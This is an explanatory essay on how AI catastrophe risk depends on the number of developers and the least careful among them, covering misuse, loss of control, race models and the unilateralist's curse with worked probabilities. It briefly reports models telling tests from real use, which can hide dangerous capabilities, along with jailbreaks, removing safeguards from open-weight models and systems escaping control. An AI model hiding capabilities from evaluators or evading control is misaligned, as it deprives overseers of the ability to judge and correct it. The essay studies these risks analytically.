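# How AI risk depends on the number of developers and on the least careful among them

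## What does it mean to ask who would have to build dangerous AI?

The chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe depends partly on who builds it. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from AI, argue that the least careful organisation able to build a dangerous system will decide what happens to everyone, however careful the others are. Others doubt this, for example because careless organisations may be too far behind to matter, or because careful ones may be able to stop them. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how many organisations have the necessary chips and staff, and partly due to loose wording. "Anyone could build it" and "someone will build it" are different claims, and neither implies that building it ends in disaster.

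### The terms

A *developer* is an organisation or person that trains an AI system or substantially modifies one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are developers, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names them as companies that openly aim to build systems better than people at most cognitive tasks. A student who downloads someone else's model and retrains it until it stops refusing requests is also a developer, and needs only a tiny fraction of the money the companies needed.

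The *frontier* consists of the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were at or near it. A system drops off the frontier when better ones appear, but it remains as capable as before. So a system that is dangerous when it first appears at the frontier will still be dangerous two years later, when it is far behind the best systems and many more developers can match it.

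*Dangerous AI* means a system able to cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses it or because its developer loses control of it. A system that could guide a novice through every step to releasing a contagious, lethal virus would qualify. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment with a system that would not. Researchers changed the scoring of a system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. That system does not meet the definition because someone would still have to make the chemicals and spread them.

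A *catastrophe* is an event that kills a very large number of people or does comparable lasting harm. The Black Death, which killed perhaps 200 million people, is far above this threshold, while the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13, is far below it. Writers on AI set different thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues include pandemics that kill millions or billions, and they reserve the word "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. Barnett and Scher worry mostly about extinction. An argument that one careless developer is enough to cause a million deaths may well fail for human extinction.

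*Care* is how much money, time and capability a developer gives up to lower the chance that its system causes a catastrophe. For example, filtering dangerous biology out of the training data takes work and makes the model less capable in biology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

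*Promptness* is how soon a developer detects, discloses and acts on evidence of danger. A company that learns users can get working pathogen instructions out of its model might switch the model off that day, or it might spend three months discussing what to do. A developer with good intentions may still be slow, because it has to notice the problem first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which could hide a dangerous capability until after release. A developer can also be careful without being prompt, if it tests at length before release but responds slowly to everything it hears afterwards.

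### Training a model and copying one

Nearly all leading AI systems are built with deep learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The program passes data through layers of simple connected units. Whenever it makes a mistake, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, and it repeats this over a very large body of text, images or other data. These strengths, called weights or parameters, hold what the model has learned. Developers then train the model further (post-training) to make it more useful, better at reasoning or less likely to help with harmful requests.

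All this takes many specialised chips, large datasets and scarce technical staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. It also finds that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. This is some reason to count people who modify existing models as developers, since much of a system's capability is now added after the most expensive step.

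The whole effort produces a set of numbers that fits in computer files. Whoever has the files has the model, and copying them costs next to nothing compared with producing them. Anyone with a copy still needs chips to run the model but doesn't have to repeat the training.

Outsiders get the files in two main ways. Sometimes the developer publishes them, making the system an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of such a release as international and irreversible, with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove; it rates filtering the training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards. The other way is theft. Barnett and Scher expect that AI companies will develop advanced systems before they can secure their weights against determined states, and that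 adversaries of the United States will steal the weights. This is a forecast, but the cost difference alone gives a rival plenty of reason to try.

Most people don't have a model's weights and only send requests to it on the company's computers. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes what each kind of access allows. Anyone who can send requests can attempt a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards. Retraining the model requires at least a service that permits it. Methods that work directly on the model's internal activity require the weights, so for a closed model only its designers can use them. Publishing the weights makes all three methods available to everyone. It also makes a quick response nearly useless, because a developer that discovers a danger a week later can no longer shut the model off.

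The number of organisations able to train a frontier model may be a poor guide to the number able to use one as they please. When a developer trains a model with great care and then publishes it, many others can use it, and nobody has examined how careful they are.

### Four questions that people run together

Asking who would have to build dangerous AI for things to go wrong involves at least four separate questions:

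- How many developers *can* build a dangerous system, given what it costs and what they know?
- How many of those *will* build one?
- How much does their *care* differ?
- Is *one failure* enough for a catastrophe, or can the rest of the world absorb it?

Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. The estimate doesn't cover how many of them would want to start a pandemic, a number that is unknown but presumably tiny, or how well their laboratories prevent accidents. Whether one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe depends on the agent. A nerve gas harms only the people it reaches, but a virus can spread from them to others. The omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection and sequencing, so a single release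 of something equally contagious and far deadlier might be enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to cause one. They conclude that if AI assistants give those skills to orders of magnitude more people, the risk grows by orders of magnitude too. This follows only if the newcomers are as likely to want a pandemic as the experts were. They might be more likely to want one, because years of training in virology probably screen out some disturbed or impulsive people. But they might also be less likely to carry it through, because a person who needs an assistant for every step may give up at the first obstacle the assistant can't remove. In either case, the risk still seems to me to rise with the number of people, but it is an assumption that it rises proportionally.

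### Why numbers matter differently for misuse and loss of control

*Misuse* is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. *Loss of control* is harm done by an AI system that pursues aims its developer did not intend and that the developer cannot stop. Both risks can grow as more developers appear, but they depend on different quantities.

For misuse, the relevant number is how many people have access. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates this with three cases: one person with a rock might harm 5 people, one with a bomb 100, and one with a nuclear weapon 250,000. These figures are only illustrative (no individual has ever had a nuclear weapon to use alone), but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. If many people have a sufficiently destructive tool, it takes only one of them to cause a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts almost a billion users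 of general-purpose AI. If only one in a hundred million of them wanted to kill on a vast scale, that would still be about ten people. Whether those ten could cause a catastrophe depends on whether the systems they can reach are dangerous and whether the safeguards hold. A single developer with a billion users and weak safeguards could therefore create more misuse risk than fifty developers who use their systems only internally.

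Loss of control can happen if one developer fails to keep a sufficiently powerful system in check, even if no user intends harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives two ways this could come about: misalignment, in which the system's goals deviate from what people intended, and malfunction, in which the goals are fine but the system stops working as intended. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the risk into the probability that someone deploys a misaligned system and the harm to expect if they do. On this account, estimating the risk means counting systems and the developers responsible for them, which are far fewer than users. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, developers already use AI internally to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight. A system could therefore escape control even if it has not been released to the public.

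Barnett and Scher rate the risks of misuse and loss of control separately for different possible futures. In a world much like today's, with private companies racing and governments mostly standing back, they rate both risks as high. If the US government instead concentrates development in one closely guarded national project, they rate misuse as low but loss of control as still high. Keeping terrorists out does little to stop the project from rushing and misjudging its own system. The ratings are the two researchers' own judgement, and both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose favoured policy is an international halt. The particular ratings therefore deserve some caution, though the reason for rating the two risks separately doesn't depend on them.

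Access to AI systems also affects the risk of loss of control, but only by turning users into developers. Barnett and Scher point out that when AI systems that can help with AI research spread widely, more actors become able to do frontier work, and any coordinated pause gets harder to arrange.

### Where the idea came from

The best-known early statement is a quip by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called it "Moore's Law of Mad Science". According to this law, the IQ a person needs in order to destroy the world falls by a point every year and a half. The name refers to the observation that chips improve at a steady rate. Yudkowsky was then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The line appears in his chapter on AI and global risk in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). Yudkowsky (2006) announced a draft of the chapter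 on 4 June 2006 in *Two draft papers*, a message to several mailing lists, and a version from that year already contains the line.

He offered no data for the rate and evidently didn't mean it as a measurement. Just before it in the chapter, he makes the serious point that more computing power lowers the sophistication needed to build AI but does nothing to make the AI safe. That point is about who can build AI, and it applies better to copying and modifying a model than to training one at the frontier, where the need for hundreds of millions of dollars is currently a bigger obstacle than the need for intelligence.

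The same chapter is more useful on whether one failure is enough. Yudkowsky sorted strategies for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. Some need everyone, so a single defector can ruin them, while others need a majority, or only one well-funded group that succeeds at a specific task. Which kind can work depends on what AI turns out to be able to do. If no single system can do global damage, and a majority of safe systems can protect people from the few unsafe ones, then it is enough for most developers to build safe systems. If the first system past some threshold can either destroy humanity or prevent every later threat, the outcome depends on that system. If one system can destroy humanity despite all protection, and no system can stop people from building more, then only unanimous cooperation would help. He compared this last case to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace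 of clubs must come up eventually.

Yudkowsky thought this last arrangement unlikely, and said that if it held we would be doomed. Despite his line about falling IQ, he thought the earliest developer was more likely to decide the outcome than the least careful one. He also held that whether a lone defector can cause global catastrophe is a fact of nature that people cannot change. That looks too strong, since the damage one system can do also depends on what defences other people have prepared.

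The race models of the 2010s made the first-mover case precise. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI causes a disaster with a probability of one minus the team's safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30 percent chance of disaster. The journal *AI & Society* published the model in 2016.

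In this model, rivals matter because they tempt the winner to cut corners on safety, and more rivals usually mean more danger. But the losers' carelessness does no direct harm, because their systems never get built. In the version where each team knows only its own capability, the most capable team always wins and chooses at least as much safety as any rival, and the least careful team comes last.

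In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues described a different situation, in which several research groups each have a system that could help people make bioweapons, and any one of them can publish it. The groups have no race to win, and the one least averse to risk may decide for all of them whether the system is published.

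## Why might the least careful developer matter more than the average one?

In general form, the argument that the least careful developer decides for everyone runs like this:

1. Several developers can build dangerous AI, or soon will be able to.
2. They differ in care, and the least careful of them will build it anyway.
3. A system built with less care is more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. One catastrophe is enough, because the safe systems other developers have built don't undo it.
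5. So the chance of a catastrophe depends mainly on the least careful developer, and much less on how careful developers are on average.

Premise 4 holds only if nobody can stop the failed system in time. Even if that is true, the premises don't support the word "mainly" in the conclusion. They imply only that the total risk is at least as high as the least careful developer's. If that developer has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the world faces at least a 5 percent chance. But if nine others have a 4 percent chance each, those nine together account for most of the risk. Whether the conclusion holds depends on how the developers' risks combine.

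### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists faced a similar problem with public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit everyone, including people who didn't help pay. The textbook approach adds up what each person contributes. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. Under his weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone contributed, while under his best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), a correction to a diagram in his 1983 paper, Hirshleifer writes the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is what the community ends up with.

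Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* explains the three rules with city walls. If a wall's strength depends on the total work put into it, every builder's effort counts. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over the lowest point, only that point matters. If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters. Three builders who manage 2, 5 and 8 metres therefore provide 15 metres of protection under the first rule, 2 under the second and 8 under the third.

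*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes parts of AI safety that fit each rule. The paper treats shared standards for assessing AI systems as a sum, because they need many contributors. A breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) would be a best shot, because everyone can use what one team discovers. The paper places basic safety and monitoring under the weakest-link rule and compares them to disease surveillance, because an outbreak that starts in one badly monitored country can spread to all the others.

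The disease comparison doesn't quite fit the weakest-link rule, though. A pandemic can start in any badly monitored country, so the risk doesn't depend only on the worst one. If twenty countries monitor poorly, fixing the worst still leaves nineteen where a pandemic could start. In a true weakest-link case, improving those nineteen would achieve nothing until the worst one improved. People who make the argument about careless developers often conflate two separate claims, that any one failure is enough and that only the worst developer counts.

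The race model by Armstrong and colleagues follows none of Hirshleifer's rules, because only the winner's care matters. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, points out that the model assumes all the other groups stop working once one succeeds. That hasn't happened so far. Google released Gemini 3 Pro a few months after OpenAI released GPT-5, and both companies continued their work. The assumption could still come true if some later system is powerful enough to stop its developer's rivals.

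Most real situations probably mix these rules. Hirshleifer describes cases between the sum and the weakest link, in which one ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives the smallest the most weight. Suppose three developers' care is 1, 4 and 9 on some scale, and the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The total is 1 + 2 + 2.25 = 5.25. One more unit of care from the least careful developer adds 1 to the total, while one more from the most careful adds only 0.25. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls such cases "weaker-link" and treats Hirshleifer's weakest link as the extreme case.

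The rule also affects how people behave. Theory predicts that they will free ride (leave the work to others) least under the weakest-link rule, where anyone who skimps lowers their own share too, and most under the best-shot rule, where they can hope that somebody else will do the job. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found strong experimental support for this prediction.

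This is only mildly encouraging for AI, where a developer that skimps on safety may also win customers. Polborn finds that this kind of competition considerably weakens Hirshleifer's result. A developer that believes it is in a weakest-link case also has a reason to be no more careful than its least careful rival, since it would gain nothing from the extra care. If the risks add up instead, that is a serious mistake, because each precaution it drops makes a catastrophe more likely.

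### Two groups of ten developers

Let pᵢ be the chance that developer i's system causes a catastrophe over some period, say ten years. Suppose the failures are independent, meaning that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that nobody fails is then the product of the individual chances of not failing, so

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

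If ten developers each have the same 2 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all ten avoid one is 0.98 to the tenth power, or 81.7 percent. The total risk is therefore 18.3 percent.

In an uneven group, nine developers might have a risk of 0.2 percent each and the tenth a risk of 18.2 percent. The average is still 2 percent. The careless developer is 91 times as dangerous as each of the others, but the total risk is 19.7 percent, only slightly higher than if all ten had a risk of 2 percent.

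The totals are close because small, independent risks combine to almost their sum, which is 20 percent in both groups. The true total is a little lower because the sum counts a future more than once if two or more developers fail in it. Such futures are rarer when one developer holds most of the risk, so the uneven group's total is slightly higher. However we divide 20 percentage points among ten independent developers, the total stays between 18.3 and 20 percent. Someone who only wants to estimate the total risk therefore needs just the number of developers and their average risk.

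Anyone who wants to reduce the danger needs to know how the risk is divided among developers. Removing one developer from the even group lowers the total from 18.3 to 16.6 percent. Removing the careless developer from the uneven group lowers it from 19.7 to 1.8 percent, while removing one of the other nine lowers it only to 19.5 percent. Halving the careless developer's risk lowers the uneven group's total to 10.7 percent, but halving the risk of all nine careful developers lowers it only to 18.9 percent.

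A regulator that can inspect only one developer could therefore pick at random from the even group, but in the uneven group it should inspect the careless one. This assumes the regulator can identify the careless developer, which may be difficult because that developer may well publish the least about its precautions.

### When developers fail for the same reason

AI developers' failures are probably not independent. The leading developers all use deep learning, hire from the same pool of researchers and copy one another's safety techniques. If a widely used technique has a hidden flaw, it could fail for everyone at once. In the extreme case, the ten developers in the even group either all fail or all succeed. The total risk is then 2 percent instead of 18.3 percent, the same as for one developer alone.

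Correlation can make having many developers much less dangerous than it looks, but it also makes the least careful one more important, as in Polborn's model. There, the technology causes a catastrophe if its power exceeds a critical level, which is the same for everyone and which nobody knows in advance. Each player chooses how tightly to restrain its own version, and looser restraints make the technology both more powerful and more dangerous. A catastrophe happens if the player with the loosest restraints exceeds the critical level, however far below it the others stay. The probability of a catastrophe therefore depends only on the most reckless choice, which is the weakest-link rule.

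Polborn's leading example is the fear among some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme in the Second World War, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. Polborn calls this precision "pure fantasy". Either physics allowed the atmosphere to ignite or it didn't, and the physicists should have asked how likely their model was to be wrong. Polborn suggests that 1 percent might have been a more realistic estimate. If it was, five countries testing identical bombs would have run the same 1 percent risk as one country, because the atmosphere would have ignited for all of them or for none. A sixth country with a much bigger bomb would have added risk, because it might have crossed a threshold the others had stayed below.

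The same reasoning applies to the uneven group of AI developers. If they all face the same unknown threshold, the careless developer fails whenever a careful one would, and in many other cases too. The total risk is then the careless developer's own risk, 18.2 percent. The table compares this with independent failures and with a winner-decides case in which some developer is certain to finish first and each has an equal chance of doing so.

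| How the risks combine | Even group: ten at 2% | Uneven group: nine at 0.2%, one at 18.2% | Uneven group without the careless developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 18.3% | 19.7% | 1.8% |
| One shared threshold | 2% | 18.2% | 0.2% |
| First to finish decides | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |

With a shared threshold, the average is a very poor guide to the risk. Both groups have an average risk of 2 percent, but one is nine times as dangerous as the other. In the winner-decides case, the average is enough if every developer has the same chance of winning. But if cutting corners gave the careless developer an even chance of beating the other nine, the risk would rise from 2 to 9.2 percent.

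Which row fits AI best may depend on the kind of harm. Misuse looks like a weakest-link case when the attacker can choose among models. Someone who wants help with a bioweapon and can use ten models will end up with the one that refuses least, so good safeguards on the other nine won't stop them. When attackers are impulsive and only try the model already on their phone, every developer's safeguards count and the risks are closer to a sum. For loss of control, the best fit largely depends on the cause. A basic flaw in how everyone trains AI systems would act like a shared threshold. A mistake by one company's engineers, such as leaving a test system connected to the internet, is closer to an independent failure.

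### Why the least careful gets worse as numbers grow

Suppose each developer's level of care is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The expected average is 0.5 however many developers there are, but the expected lowest value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of developers. With four developers it is 0.20, and with nineteen it is 0.05.

The chance that one developer's care exceeds some value x is 1 − x, so the chance that all n exceed it is (1 − x)ⁿ. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the expected minimum, 1/(n + 1). Equivalently, n random points on a line from 0 to 1 cut it into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, and the lowest point lies at the end of the first piece.

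Meanwhile, the expected highest value rises from 0.80 with four developers to 0.95 with nineteen. Adding developers therefore helps in a best-shot case and hurts in a weakest-link case. In a winner-decides case with a random winner, the expected care stays at 0.5. Varian reaches a similar conclusion for computer systems that many people maintain. When people's costs of effort differ, adding people makes a weakest-link system less reliable but makes a system that depends on total effort more reliable.

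Varian also shows that if everyone is identical, the reliability of a weakest-link system is the same for any number of people. So adding developers to such a system does harm only if they differ in care. A minimum standard would limit the harm. If the law kept every developer's care at 0.5 or above, and care varied evenly between 0.5 and 1, the expected lowest value would be 0.60 with four developers and 0.525 with nineteen.

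Most of the drop also comes with the first few developers added. Going from one developer to four lowers the expected minimum by 0.30, but going from nineteen to twenty-two lowers it by less than 0.01. If this picture is roughly right, adding developers beyond about twenty makes little difference to how careless the least careful one is.

Real developers aren't random draws. Having to raise billions of dollars may screen out extremely careless people, or it may favour people who are willing to hurry. The arithmetic shows only that we shouldn't expect the least careful of many developers to be close to the average.

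### When catastrophe is already likely

So far the individual risks have been small. If they are large, catastrophe may be *overdetermined*, meaning that each of several developers would have been enough to cause it, so removing any one of them would change little.

Suppose each developer has an independent 80 percent chance of building AI that could kill everyone, and a 10 percent chance of having made it safe by the time it is built. The first developer to build such an AI decides the outcome, because a safe system would prevent later unsafe ones. With one developer, the chance of doom is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. With two, the chance that at least one of them builds such a system is 96 percent, so the chance of doom is 86.4 percent. With three, it is 89.28 percent.

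The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points of risk, even though it would create a 72 percent risk if it were alone. The same is true of each of the other two. The three contributions total less than 9 points out of 89. Nearly all of the danger would remain if any single developer quit, and it would go away only if all three did. Whether adding so little would excuse any of them is a separate, moral question.

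Something similar holds when the failures are independent and any one of them is enough to cause catastrophe. Removing a developer then lowers the total risk by that developer's own risk multiplied by the chance that no other developer fails. In the uneven group, the other nine developers have a 98.2 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so removing the careless one lowers the total risk by 18.2 × 0.982, or 17.9 percentage points. If the other nine had only a 10 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, removing the careless developer would lower it by 1.8 points.

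The least careful developer therefore matters most when everyone else is fairly safe. Someone who thinks all the leading companies are reckless has less reason to single out the worst one.

### When differences in care don't matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold an extreme version of that view. The "it" in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every mental task. In the book's central sentence, quoted in a Lawfare review, they predict that everyone on Earth will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the book's website, they say they don't think any team using modern methods could avoid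 a catastrophe. They add that today's companies would almost certainly fail even if success were possible, and that the more cautious ones are still reckless.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, any developer that builds superintelligence with present methods runs a risk close to 100 percent, so it hardly matters whether the most careful or the least careful one builds it first. Steven Adler stresses in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they don't consider the problem unsolvable. They think people could solve it by trial and error, as the pioneers of flight did, if failures left anyone around to try again, but the first failure with superintelligence might not.

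Much of the disagreement is about what developers can learn from weaker systems. Roughly human-level AI may exist for several years before any AI could take over the world, which would give developers time to find and fix faults. Defenders of the book's position answer that methods tested only on systems whose failure is survivable must still work the first time they are used on a system that could kill everyone. Some critics accept this but deny that it makes failure likely, because the later systems may resemble the earlier ones in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia without having been tested there. If these critics are right, a developer's care does matter, because one that spends those years testing would be a good deal safer than one that doesn't.

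Even on Yudkowsky and Soares's view, a developer's willingness not to build superintelligence at all is a kind of care that matters a great deal. They want an international ban. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It website, they warn that some nations might be reckless enough to go ahead anyway, and they call for monitoring and enforcement. Suppose ten developers could each build superintelligence, and each had an independent 95 percent chance of honouring the ban. The chance that all ten would honour it is about 60 percent. So the developer least willing to hold back could still decide the outcome, although on this view its precautions while building would make no difference.

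Differences in care would also hardly matter if safety took very little time and money. If a week's work removed almost all of the risk, even a developer that cared only about its own survival would do it. Making safety easier wouldn't help against someone who downloads an open-weight model and strips out the safeguards, since that person isn't trying to save time or money.

Between these extremes, safety is possible but costly. Suppose a careful developer spends 20 percent of its budget on safety and a careless one spends 1 percent, and that their failures are independent. The risks here are made up for illustration:

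- If no known method works, each might have a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Stopping the careless developer lowers the total from 99 to 90 percent.
- If safety is nearly free, even 1 percent of a budget buys all the safety there is, and each might have a risk of 0.1 percent. Stopping the careless developer lowers the total from 0.2 to 0.1 percent.
- If safety works but is expensive, the careful developer might have a risk of 1 percent and the careless one 30 percent. Stopping the careless developer lowers the total from 31 percent to 1 percent.

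For misuse, present-day AI looks most like the case where safety takes substantial resources. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data gives some protection, but the resources it takes give a developer in a hurry a reason to skip it. For superintelligence, it is much harder to tell which case applies, because nobody has yet been able to see whether a careful developer does any better than a careless one.

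## Does each additional developer raise the risk?

The calculations so far treated each developer's risk as fixed, but developers react to one another. A company that hears of a new rival might cut its testing short, or it might conclude that it can't win and take its time. Formal models give different answers about whether more developers raise the risk. In one, the risk grows with the number of developers even if they all mean well, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them misjudges. In another, five racing teams are usually more dangerous than two but can also be safer. In a third, the risk is highest with two competitors and falls as more join.

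### Well-meaning developers who misjudge

Having more developers can raise the risk even if none of them is greedy or careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the temperature drops for all of them. The *unilateralist's curse* is that when any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody, the group takes too many such steps, because the most optimistic member in effect decides. A real example is Thomas Austin, one of many people who could have imported rabbits into Australia. He brought in a dozen or two in 1859, expecting them to do little harm.

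Suppose ten developers have each built a similar system, and releasing any of them would be a mistake. Each developer tests its system honestly but has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer releases its system is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With twenty developers, it would be about 64 percent.

In the model, a figure like 5 percent depends on how bad the step is and how unreliable people's estimates are. Let V be the step's true value, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each developer's estimate is V plus a random error, and the developer acts if its estimate is above zero. If F(d) is the chance that an error is smaller than d, a developer wrongly acts with probability p = 1 − F(−V). At least one of N developers does so with probability

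1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose the developers' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If V is −1, a single developer wrongly releases the system 16 percent of the time, and at least one of four does so about 50 percent of the time. If V is −3, the chance that at least one of ten does so is only 1.3 percent. The curse is therefore worst for systems whose danger is hard to detect.

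Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse. The simplest is for developers to share their evidence and debate it before anyone acts. This fails if they still disagree afterwards, or if sharing the evidence is itself dangerous, as with instructions for making a virus.

Developers who can't talk to one another can still correct for the curse. Sensible bidders at an auction know that the winner is often the person who overestimated the most, so they bid less than they think the item is worth. Similarly, a developer can ask what it would believe about its system if every other developer had decided against release. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where good and bad steps are equally common and the errors are as large as the real differences in value. In that case, each of two developers should act only if its own estimate is above 0.54, and each of four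 only if its estimate is above 1.

These thresholds have a large effect. For a step with a value of −1, the chance that someone wrongly acts is 16 percent with one developer, 12 percent with two and 9 percent with four. The risk now falls as developers are added because each one demands stronger evidence. For this reason, the post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects any kind of agent. But the correction requires each developer to know roughly how many others there are, trust them to use the same threshold, and care about the common good. A company that expects to profit from an early release has little reason to demand more evidence than its rivals do.

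The remaining remedy is to leave the decision to the group. A developer can obey an existing law, accept a majority vote, or act only if it thinks a majority would vote in favor. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources) until they had discussed its safety. They kept to this until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. In the example of ten developers, a majority vote would be wrong only if six or more made the same mistake. If each developer has an independent 5 percent chance of error, the chance of that is about three in a million. Voting doesn't help if all ten rely on the same flawed test, because they will all make the same mistake.

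Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support them. Much of what people now see as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers even though most officials with access to them presumably opposed a leak, and the papers showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have offset the curse in the past.

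The historical record is weak evidence about AI catastrophes, because nobody would be left to look back on a unilateral act that killed everyone. Wrongly withholding a system is easier to correct than wrongly publishing a model's weights, because the developer can release the system later but can't take the weights back.

### Teams that want to win

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team tries to get the highest score rather than to serve the common good. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and how much safety it chooses depends on two other quantities.

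Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The other is µ, the weight of capability. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, while its safety level lies between 0 and 1. When µ is 1, a team can make up for almost any lack of capability by dropping all its precautions, but when µ is 4, doing so makes up for at most a quarter of the possible range of capability.

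Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. This is less odd than it sounds, because a team may know its budget and staff but have no idea what building advanced AI will take. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s. Now let one team consider lowering its own level by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it, because its AI works with probability s. Losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e). The difference is es, so it gains ε × es/µ.
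- It already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. This costs it ε/n.

The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, so es/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore

1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, and 0 otherwise.

With e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 80 percent with five and 90 percent with ten. Adding teams doesn't change what a team gains by skimping on safety, but it reduces the expected harm to that team. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals.

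The picture changes if each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A highly capable team will probably win without taking risks, so it can afford to be careful, while a weak team may have to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues find that each team chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Integrating over the winner's possible capabilities gives the probability of disaster. If µ is less than en − e + 1, it is

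1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)],

and otherwise it is

(en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ].

They also solve the case in which everyone's capability is public. The top team's safety level is then its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, e, again capped at 1. The table gives the risk of disaster in all three cases when enmity is 0.5.

| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 4 | Five teams, µ = 4 |
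|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

When teams know only their own capability, five teams are more dangerous than two at µ = 1 but slightly safer at µ = 4, because adding teams has two opposing effects. A team with capability x takes less care when it has more rivals, choosing a safety level of x/1.5 with one rival but only x/3 with four. However, the winner of a race with more teams is more capable on average, and more capable teams choose higher safety levels.

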